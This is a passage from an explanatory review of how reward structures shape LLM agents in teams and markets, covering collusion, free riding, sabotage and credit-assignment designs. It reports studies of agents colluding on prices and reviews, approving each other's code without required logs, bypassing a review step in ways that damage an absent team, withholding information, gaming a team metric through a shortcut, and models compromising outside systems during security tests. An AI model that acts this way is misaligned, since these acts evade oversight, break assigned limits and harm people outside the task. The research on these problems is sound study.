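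Differences between sellers had a large effect even when there were only two. Prices were about 10 percent above the competitive level when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and 7 percent above it when one had less information about the other's past prices. Like the workers in the earlier example who agree to slack off, a seller is more likely to keep to an understanding if it gives weight to future profits and can detect a breach. Pairing a language model with an older type of learning program also kept prices low. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

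Adding participants may not protect against collusion if allies can arrange to deal with each other. Li and colleagues simulated a conference in which simple programs acted as 10,000 reviewers, including an alliance of 20. With random assignment, allies rarely reviewed one another, and inflated scores got only 0.24 percent of their papers accepted. That share rose to 71 percent when the conference granted 30 percent of the allies' requests to review each other's papers.

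Collusion can also spread by imitation. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) placed eight copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a game where collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined. Copies that joined gained 20 percent if it succeeded and lost 20 percent if it failed, while the others kept what they had. To maximize its expected payoff, an agent should therefore join if it estimates that success is more likely than failure.

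When collusion needed four agents to succeed, about 77 percent of the untrained copies colluded. Training the model against collusion reduced this to 57 or 36 percent, depending on the method. But the agents saw everyone's choices and results after each round, and collusion grew again as it succeeded. When success required six or eight agents, early failures discouraged collusion instead. The simulations lasted only three rounds of learning, so they cannot show where these trends would have ended.

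Models also differ in whether they will enter an unfair arrangement. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), Zeng and Rudzicz offered twelve models a private alliance and told them that it would be unfair to the other players. Ten accepted at least 98 percent of the time. The other two refused, but they often accepted the same offer when it was described neutrally. Two of the ten that accepted mostly failed to form an alliance because they kept approaching a model that always refused.

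### Collusion after the reward stops

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether removing a reward that leads agents to collude would stop the collusion. The study used pairs of agents that checked each other's work on computer code. An agent was supposed to approve its partner's work only after receiving a complete log of how the partner had done it. But the logs were too long for the messages the agents could exchange, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. The reward usually favored approval, and many pairs began to approve each other's work based on a summary.

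Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models and restarted them under different conditions. When the agents learned that the reward had ended, GPT-6-Luna pairs still approved each other's work in 56 percent of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pairs in 97 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in all of them. Fining the agents for each improper approval did not reliably stop them. An audit message that named the violation reduced the GPT-6-Luna rate to 19 percent, but the other two models stayed above 80 percent.

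Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended the mutual approvals, because the newcomer always followed the rule. The remaining agent still approved improperly in more than half of its verdicts. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to approve improperly too within five episodes. Both agents followed the rule again after their memories were wiped.

These pairs broke a rule that they could follow only by rejecting all work, so they may have seen summaries as a sensible workaround rather than a conspiracy. Evidence for this view is that when Cahyono removed the message limit and the agents could read the complete logs, they rejected deliberately faulty work in 133 of 135 cases. Sellers who profit from high prices may not return to competition as easily.

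### Favors that harm someone else

LLM agents often help each other even when their reward gives them no reason to. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks and no shared reward. Each agent owned certain files, and an agent that needed to change another agent's file had to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, the file's owner could still make the change as a favor.

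Agents did each other such favors in 58.8 percent of runs in one set of simulated software projects and in 95 percent of runs in a more realistic set. The favors stayed within each agent's permissions but bypassed the review. Some tasks contained a trap, where one way of helping would damage the work of an absent team. On these tasks, 43.7 percent of completed favors harmed that team, even though a safe alternative always existed.

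The effect resembles collusion, since two agents cooperate and an outsider suffers, but the helper gained nothing and neither agent knew about the harm in advance. An agent that would refuse to sabotage a visible rival could therefore still damage the work of a team it never meets. A designer who looks only for negative peer weights would miss this problem, because the peer weight here was zero and the agents were too willing to help.

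### From simulations to deployed agents

These experiments can isolate the effect of changing the instructions because everything else can stay the same. Kanchi's agents, for example, had the same tools and permissions whether or not they were rivals. But the situations make harm unusually profitable or easy, so the rates don't predict how often deployed agents would cause harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes of one condition after the instructions had listed the action and stated its consequences. A deployed agent might never see such a list, or it might see one routinely if its software displays everything it can do.

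There is also evidence from outside simulations that agents overstep their assignments. Kanchi cites Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that Claude models had compromised three outside organizations during security evaluations, wrongly believing that every system they could reach was part of the test. The incident shows the gap between what agents are permitted to do and what they are assigned to do can cause real damage. It does not show that agents sabotage rivals in practice, because the models were not competing with the organizations they harmed.

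Results for one model may not hold for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in opposite ways in the same situation, and several of the other studies used models more than a year old. Many also paired copies of a single model, whereas agents from different companies may find it harder to coordinate. But using different models does not reliably prevent collusion. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a different model and kept the reward in place, the improper approvals returned in 69 of 90 runs.

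The instructions in these experiments usually describe the contest, but competition can also shape agents that know nothing about it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents that used the same model with different instructions. Modified copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that ran out of money. The agents never learned how the market paid, how well they were doing or that they had competitors.

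Agents' accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 percent in another that charged for the length of their output and ignored mistakes. The agents in the second market lowered their charges by working less carefully, although the market never rewarded errors. They could not affect one another, so it remains unclear whether the same process would favor agents that sabotage their rivals.

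## What do AI agents do when they share a reward?

Holmström's theorem suggests that agents that share a reward will each leave too much of the costly work to the others. With LLM agents, experimenters can set the cost of the work and each agent's share of its value, then check whether an agent works when the theory predicts it will.

### The share at which helping pays

Malenfant designed the game with the hidden hazard to test Holmström's reasoning. Each of two agents chooses among several options with visible values, and one of the options is unsafe. Only the agent's partner can find out which one and post a warning. Doing so lowers the partner's payoff by k and means giving up the chance to answer an easy question of its own, worth 0.35. If both agents choose their best safe option, the team earns 1 point, and each agent receives a share α of it.

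In the main test, a program played the partner and always did its part, so the team succeeded only if the agent helped. The agent also earned 0.15 for its own correct choice either way. Its payoffs were therefore

helping: 0.15 + α − k

not helping: 0.15 + 0.35

and helping pays when α is greater than 0.35 + k. At a cost of 0.10, the agent needs at least 45 percent of the team reward. For the pair, helping brings in 1 point at a total cost of 0.45, so it is worthwhile however they divide the reward. An agent with a 40 percent share should help for the team's sake but loses 0.05 by doing so.

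Malenfant tried 67 combinations of cost and share, with 45 decisions for each model in each combination.

| Model | Share at which it helped half the time (cost 0.10, prediction 0.45) | Average error over nine costs | Helped when it lost 0.05 | Helped when it lost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.013 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.47 | 0.024 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.42 | 0.030 | 15% | 59% |
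| Muse Spark 1.1 | None | None | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | None | 99.8% | 97% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra followed the predicted boundary closely. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 helped more than half the time at every share, so they had no boundary to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 switched near the predicted boundary but helped more often when it had more to lose. An agent that weighed its partner's safety against its own loss would help less often in that case, so Opus 4.8's small average error overstates how well the prediction fits its behavior.

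The test displayed both payoffs, so it measures whether a model acts on a known incentive, not whether it can work out the incentive itself. Models were also asked for a short explanation that included "a safety-or-format check", which may have encouraged some of them to put the partner's safety first.

### When the partner can refuse too

Helping is riskier when the partner is another LLM agent. With equal shares and a cost of 0.10, an agent's payoffs are:

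| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent doesn't help | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents helping is an equilibrium, but so is neither helping, just as two idle workers have no reason to start working for the team bonus. An agent that helps gains 0.05 if its partner also helps and loses 0.45 if its partner doesn't. A selfish agent should therefore help only if it is at least 90 percent sure that its partner will.

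GPT-5.6 Sol always helped in this setting, and its teams always succeeded. Opus 4.8 helped 90 percent of the time, and 78 percent of its teams succeeded. Fable 5 had almost always helped the scripted partner at a loss to itself, but here it helped only 27 percent of the time and none of its teams succeeded, possibly because the scripted partner was certain to make the unsafe choice without help, whereas here the benefit of helping depended on what the other agent did. Some failures were formatting errors, since about half of the replies from Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 broke the rules of the game.

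GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, was less selfish here than in the scripted test. When the cost of helping is above 0.15, an agent gains by leaving the helping to its partner, but both are better off if both help as long as the cost is below 0.30. Sol still helped about 80 percent of the time at a cost of 0.25, and it didn't stop almost completely until the cost was 0.40. The instructions in the scripted test had told Sol to pursue its private payoff, so its strict selfishness there may have been obedience to that instruction rather than a fixed tendency.

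Helping is riskier in larger teams because everyone has to succeed. In a team of ten, a selfish agent should help only if each of the other nine is about 99 percent likely to help. Opus 4.8 helped 15 percent of the time in teams of this size, and none of its teams succeeded. Sol helped 96 percent of the time, but only 69 percent of its teams succeeded, because one mistake made the whole team fail.

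### Success without the costly work

Malenfant found that a team's success rate can rise while its agents help one another less. An optimization program repeatedly rewrote the instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. Team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of agents that paid to uncover a hazard fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. A principal who sees only the team's output might therefore mistake a high success rate for proof that the agents are helping one another.

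The agents had found a way to earn the whole team reward without paying for information. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value. Nobody told the agents this, but the rewritten instructions advised them to avoid the top option and take the second best.

By the rules of the game, this was an improvement, because the teams got the same result at a lower cost. But it depended on a link between an option's value and its danger, which could change. When Malenfant broke that link, success fell to 12.5 percent, and when the least valuable option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero. Muse Spark 1.1 with its original instructions succeeded 89 percent of the time in the first version and 100 percent in the second.

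The same optimization produced three sets of instructions for Opus 4.8. All three achieved perfect success in the standard game, so team success alone could not distinguish them. One set made the agents pay for the information every time, and it kept working when the pattern changed. The other two relied on the shortcut and failed when the pattern changed.

### Help that costs nothing

In Malenfant's game, an agent saves something by refusing to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that incentive. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, and each needs four pieces of information to finish a task. Other agents hold most of the pieces, and a public directory lists who has what. Agents can request or send pieces for free, and a sender keeps its own copy.

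Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, so an agent's own revenue has a peer weight of zero. But every agent is instructed to maximize the revenue of the whole system, which gives a colleague's task the same weight as its own. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work immediately. Yadav and colleagues used this number as the ceiling.

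To test whether the agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, the agents only have to answer them, so a poor result suggests they are unwilling to share. When software answers all the requests, the agents only have to ask for what they need and submit their work, so a poor result suggests they can't do the job.

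| Share of the ceiling | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it and submitting. OpenAI's o3 was good at asking and submitting but did not share readily. It completed nearly everything when the software shared information for it, and very little when it had to share the information itself.

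The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. The o3 agents mentioned deliberate withholding or bargaining in about 39 percent of their notes, while the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agents did so in none of theirs. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the agent could have shared the information without losing it.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker. It answered about 95 percent of requests when agents wrote their own, but its output fell by two-thirds when software wrote them. That drop could mean o3-mini was unwilling, since automating requests should not make a willing agent less productive. But the software asked every agent that held a missing piece, in every round, so o3-mini may instead have struggled with the number of messages.

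Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was a protocol telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit finished tasks immediately. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, or 10 percent of a task's value. The third hid other agents' revenue. The table converts their results into shares of the ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling | No remedy | Clear protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden standings |
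|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The bonus almost tripled o3's output, which fits the view that it had been unwilling to share. The 10 percent bonus was larger than it sounds, because each task needs four pieces and can generate almost $4,000 in bonuses. For GPT-5 mini, the protocol helped more than the bonus, even though its results under automation had suggested that its main problem was unwillingness. An agent that is unsure whether sharing is part of its job may look the same as one that refuses to share.

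Hiding the revenue standings helped most of the weaker models, perhaps because they had treated the standings as a contest, but Claude Sonnet 4 did 15 percent worse. Yadav and colleagues suggest that it had used the public information to coordinate. However, they also removed system messages and the agents' records of their own earlier thoughts, so hiding the standings may not have caused the drop.

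More capable models were no more cooperative in this study, but eight models are too few to rule out a connection, and all eight date from 2025 or earlier.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Economists often study free riding with a public-goods game, which works much like equal team pay. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven share one pot, a contributed token earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only about 0.23 to the contributor.

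Agents could choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without such powers. Models that reason at length before answering mostly contributed less than ordinary models:

| Model | Type | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 |
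| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 |

About 69 percent of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, while none of the ordinary models contributed so little. o1-mini's stated reason was that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff, which was correct. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation for free riding. The o3-mini result at high reasoning effort and the o1-preview result each come from a single run.

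Later studies do not support a general rule. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six games, including a public-goods game. On average, the reasoning versions came about as close to the best joint outcome as the others, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Larger models cooperated somewhat more.

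How often a model cooperates may depend more on which company made it than on whether it reasons. Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than size, reasoning ability or model generation did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, and its reasoning version did so 26.5 percent of the time.

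Cooperation also rose between some model generations and fell between others. Among Google's models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50 percent to 1.5 percent, although the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48 percent. A company that replaces a model with its successor could therefore get a much less cooperative agent, even if the reward stays the same.

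Reasoning may make models more sensitive to incentives rather than more selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than older models without reasoning. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation is each player's best choice, while the older models sometimes did not.

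### Paying a fair share for nothing

Some newer models contribute to a shared fund even when doing so cannot help anyone. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six agents each start with 40 units and can contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, the agents keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have left.

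A fair share is 20 units. If nobody pays and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, each agent can expect to keep 36 units, so a group that cares only about its average payoff should pay nothing. If nobody pays and the risk is 90 percent, each agent can expect to keep only 4 units, and paying the fair share is much better. Paying the fair share becomes the better policy when the risk rises above 50 percent.

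Four of the five models paid about the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and the money was lost. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered.

| Average payment out of 40 | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
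| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, with a selfish goal, moved from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped paying at zero risk but still paid in full at 10 percent risk. A strong dislike of risk could explain the payments at 10 percent, but not the ones they made at zero risk before they had a stated goal. Both models usually answered correctly when Huynh and colleagues asked which strategy had the higher average payoff, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

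An agent that always pays its share can succeed in a group of its own copies but fail in a mixed group. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every game. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents had paid exactly enough, so one missed payment left the group short.

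### Hundreds of agents

In the worked example, workers in a team of twelve make far less effort than workers in a team of two. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found a similar effect of group size when agents could copy successful strategies. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, some for a selfish user and some for a user who cared about the group. The models then turned these strategies into programs, which took little compute to run in groups of up to 256.

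In one simulation, 512 users could switch to the model and attitude of someone who had earned more. The table shows final welfare on a scale from 0 percent, the worst possible outcome, to 100 percent, the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared natural resource | 91% | 15% |

In the public-goods game, a contributor gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. Some happen to consist entirely of cooperative agents and do very well, so other users copy them. In large groups, a selfish agent nearly always has cooperative ones to exploit.

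This simulation shows where imitation could lead rather than what deployed agents will do, because its users chose between two prescribed attitudes and cared only about earnings. The models also differed in how well they did when a large majority of strategies were selfish. GPT-5.4 Mini produced almost the worst possible result in the public-goods game, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still did fairly well.

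Huynh and colleagues show that the outcome also depends on whom agents compare themselves with. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes least ends up with more than the others, even if the group fails. When agents copied better earners within a single group of six, selection favored Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than its partners. At a risk of 90 percent, this lowered the expected success rate to 47 percent, compared with 76 percent for a model chosen at random. When 30 agents met in randomly formed groups of six, selection at high risk favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed its fair share. A principal who keeps only a team's top earner is therefore running a tournament, even if the team shares its reward.

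### Are agents like people?

Fable 5 paid to protect a partner at a loss, which a selfish agent would never have done, and o3 withheld free information, which would have gained a selfish agent nothing. People also depart from selfish predictions. Nalbantian and Schotter's students did so under equal sharing, and Carpenter and colleagues' students did so when they counted rivals' envelopes.

But people and models depart from these predictions differently. Huynh and colleagues report that in the original human experiment on collective risk, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent. People responded to the risk, though they often contributed too little to reach the target, while most of the models contributed about the same at both levels.

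People also tend to contribute less as a game goes on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared open models with published human results. In the first round of a public-goods game, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but by the end none did. A short trial could therefore make models' behaviour seem closer to people's than it is.

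Models also differ in how often they cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, when their choice can't affect later rounds. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in that round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated in more than half of cases one round earlier.

People and models also enforce cooperation differently. In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used for comparison, people punished others about 1.7 times as often as they rewarded them. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. Rewards were enough to keep contributions high among copies of Llama 3.3 70B, but a group that never punishes may have no way to stop a member from taking the rewards and contributing nothing.

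Some influences on models' behavior have no obvious counterpart in economic theory. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions in the instructions, without changing the rules or payoffs, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

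## Which reward structures for AI agents avoid each failure?

A developer who trains a team of AI agents can reward each agent with the full value of the team's output, because the developer doesn't have to pay for training scores. An employer who did this with two workers would pay $20 for every unit worth $10. If the two workers in the example with help were AI agents, and each earned 10 points for every unit either one produced, they would choose the efficient amounts, 10 units of effort and 5 of help.

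Holmström's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the members' pay adds up to the value of their output. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar condition, budget balance, among the usual requirements for designing incentives. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) points out that training signals don't have to add up to the team's reward.

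The constraint applies again when the agents belong to another company and the reward is money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a client who pays an agent a share of the value of its answers. The client can't see which language model the agent uses or how many tokens (pieces of text) it uses for reasoning. Accuracy rises with more tokens but levels off. Suppose the agent gains from using the first token only if it gets at least 4 percent of the value. The client then does best by paying 20 percent, and the agent stops at 80 percent of the accuracy its model could reach. An agent that kept the full value would reach 96 percent. If the agent can also choose between a cheap model and a better one, it may switch to the better one only when its share passes a threshold.

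### Private costs and noise

Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers could design agents' rewards to prevent shirking, since an AI agent has no built-in dislike of work. They also compare a reward to an incomplete contract, which means nobody can be sure what a trained agent is pursuing. A peer weight therefore describes only the motive the reward supplies.

An agent that doesn't dislike work can still lose something by doing it. If the score deducts points for tokens, every extra check lowers the score of the agent that runs it. Helping may also mean giving up points, as it did in Malenfant's game with the hidden hazard.

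Giving each agent the full team reward solves most of this problem. In that game, an agent with a reliable partner would then gain by helping whenever the cost was below 0.65, which is exactly when helping benefits the pair. If the partner might refuse, the agent would need to be only 45 percent sure that the partner would help, compared with 90 percent when the two split the reward. It would still be an equilibrium for neither agent to help.

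The other difficulty is that noise grows with the size of the team. In the worked example, luck gives one agent's output a standard deviation of about 3.5 units. The standard deviation of the total is about 10.6 units for nine agents and about 35 for a hundred. One agent's extra unit still adds one unit to the total, so an agent in a team of nine needs about nine times as many trials to learn that the extra unit was worthwhile as it would if rewarded on its own output. An agent can therefore contribute little even though the reward gives it no motive to free ride.

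### Rank and individual standards

Ranking agents that share an environment gives them the same motives as human rivals. Suppose the prizes make another unit of an agent's own output worth 10 points to it. With two agents, the peer weight is −10, so another unit of the rival's output loses the agent 10 points. With n equal agents, the dispersion effect shrinks the weight to −10/(n − 1) for each peer. Agents don't gain from free riding. A pact to hold back would reduce the tokens they use, but this doesn't benefit them if their rewards don't penalize token use.

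Some systems rank agents implicitly. A program called a router picks one agent's answer, and the developer trains only the agent it picked. Ben-Gal and Tong give an example in which the router picks the first of two agents 80 percent of the time. When both agents answer correctly, removing the first would change nothing, yet it earns 0.8 points on average. They prove that this rule trains agents to get selected as well as to be useful, and that the distortion equals what the winner takes from its competitors. In eight small systems that they could calculate exactly, the rule always produced a worse result than shared reward. The distortion disappears if the router picks at random, because no agent can then displace another.

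As with people, scoring each agent by an individual standard, such as the share of tests its code passes, removes free riding but gives no reason to help. When agents need the same resources, an agent can also raise its score by stopping a peer's job that is holding up its own, even though the formula gives the peer's results no weight. In the security version of Kanchi's experiment, 43 of 44 acts of interference came from an agent that was blocked from a shared slot at that moment. Those agents also had a competitive reward, so the blocked slot was only part of the motive.

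### The full team result for everyone

When every agent receives the whole team's score, the own weight and the peer weight are both 10, which removes the motive for sabotage. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a training method of this kind for teams of language models. The method runs the whole team several times on the same task, compares each run's result with the average, and gives the adjusted score to every agent that took part.

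The noise in a shared reward seems to matter in practice. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated world learned basic tasks under a shared reward, but that the reward was harder to optimize, probably because it gave little information about whose actions had worked. Competition did not help, as achievements also fell when the experimenters let agents attack each other.

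### Rewarding marginal contribution

A developer can keep the motives of team reward and remove much of the noise by subtracting what the team would have achieved anyway:

contribution = team result − result without the agent

If a colleague produces another unit unaided, both terms rise by 10 points and the agent's score stays the same. If the agent helped the colleague produce that unit, only the first term rises and the agent gains 10 points. If the agent spoils a colleague's unit, only the first term falls and the agent loses 10 points. The peer weight is therefore 10 for changes the agent causes and zero for everything else.

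The idea predates language models. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version "wonderful life utility", because the second term describes a world in which the agent "had never existed". The comparison could instead use a default action for the agent. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* compares what the agent did with its average action, and notes that rewards of this general form align each agent's interest with the total. According to *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, the subtraction removes some of the noise from other agents and makes an agent's own effect easier to detect.

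Ben-Gal and Tong measured the difference with small language models that solved school mathematics problems. Before training, with three agents, a contribution reward produced 41 percent as much noise in one agent's updates as a shared reward did. The figure was 15 percent with six agents and 9 percent with nine. The simple example predicts 33, 17 and 11 percent, although their router deployed one answer instead of adding up every agent's output.

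They then trained teams of nine in which identical copies of an agent learned from different signals. Across three learning rates, the copy trained on the contribution reward beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the fastest rate, four of ten copies trained on shared reward became clearly worse than before training, while none trained on the contribution reward did. In teams of three, neither reward had a clear advantage. The nine agents answered in parallel and could not affect one another, so the experiment tested the effect of noise but not sabotage. It also used a random router, which made each agent's contribution easy to estimate. With a router that had learned to favor certain agents, the estimate eventually became about 15 times as noisy as shared reward.

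Estimating the second term carelessly can also bring back the motive for sabotage. Suppose two agents each write a repair for the same fault, and one working repair is enough to earn the team 10 points. If both repairs work, neither agent made a difference, so each gets zero credit. Suppose instead that the first agent secretly breaks the second one's repair. If the evaluator replays the whole job without the first agent, the second repair works, so the saboteur still gets zero. If the evaluator only deletes the first agent's repair from the finished project, nothing works, and the saboteur gets credit for all 10 points. The condition that rules this out, from Ben-Gal and Tong's theory, is that the amount the evaluator subtracts must not depend on the agent's own output.

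Full replays take a lot of computation, since a team of nine needs nine extra runs. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, such comparisons require either rerunning the environment or approximating it with a model. Only six of the 69 papers it covers deal with several agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) is one attempt to reward each agent's contribution when agents work in sequence. In its setup, each agent reads what earlier agents wrote, so removing an early one can change everything that follows.

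Malenfant used replays to stop agents from relying on a shortcut instead of paying to check for hazards. The method, called CREDIT, builds pairs of cases that look the same but have different hidden hazards, then replays each case with and without the check. A shortcut can't succeed in both cases, so only the check earns credit. Agents given instructions produced this way kept checking when the pattern behind the shortcut changed, though the smaller open models often failed to use what their partners had found.

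### Bonuses for help and contests between teams

A simpler way to encourage help is to add a small bonus to an agent's individual score when a peer's output rises. The peer weight, β, is the number of points the agent earns for each unit of that rise. Agents help when the bonus exceeds what they lose by helping, and they lose points if they sabotage a peer. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, a small sharing bonus greatly increased the output of some models that had withheld information.

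That bonus, however, rewarded sharing rather than the colleague's success. Some models began to send information that nobody had asked for, and only a rule against duplicate transfers kept them from collecting bonuses for the same piece repeatedly. A bonus for each repair would be worse, because an agent could break a peer's work and then earn points for fixing it. If the bonus depends on the peer's final output, breaking a unit lowers the agent's reward by β and repairing it raises the reward by β, so the agent gains nothing by doing both.

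In the simulated world with attacks, experimenters rewarded agents for staying close together, hoping they would learn from each other. The agents stayed closer but earned less from their actual tasks. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that researchers have studied how learning programs distribute credit more than how such bonuses do, and treats the bonuses' distribution of credit as something to measure and revise.

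Contests between teams put a positive weight on teammates' output and a negative weight on rivals'. Suppose two teams of four compete in the worked example. The luck of eight agents affects the gap between the teams, so one more unit of output raises a team's chance of winning by about four percentage points instead of eight. If every member of the winning team gets the full prize of 250 points, the weight is 10 for an agent's own output, 10 for a teammate's and −10 for a rival's. If the prize were money, it would have to be split four ways, which would cut the first two weights to 2.5 and bring back free riding.

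The agents still have a reason to harm the other team, and teammates can make the harm more profitable, as allies did in Li and colleagues' simulated conference. Both teams could also agree to hold back effort. Developers can prevent both problems by having the teams work on separate copies of the task with no way to reach each other. *Dr. MAS* does something similar when it compares repeated runs of the same team.

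### When subtracting an average creates rivals

Comparing attempts is already a standard way to train language models. In group-relative reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and the software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Like relative pay for people, this removes the effect of anything that made the task easier or harder for the whole group.

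With n attempts, the adjusted score is

own score − group average = (1 − 1/n) × own score − (1/n) × sum of the others' scores.

If the attempts are separate, nothing that happens in one can change the scores of the others, so the last term is harmless and only makes learning less noisy.

Suppose instead that four agents share an environment and are scored separately, and the software subtracts the average of the four scores from each agent's score. An agent that makes one peer lose a point raises its own adjusted score by a quarter of a point. If it makes all three peers lose a point, for instance by jamming a tool they all need, its adjusted score rises by three-quarters of a point, as much as if it had earned a point honestly. With two agents, the weights on an agent's own score and its peer's are ½ and −½, the same as in Kanchi's fully competitive reward. A developer could therefore create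 a tournament unintentionally, without mentioning rivals in the instructions.

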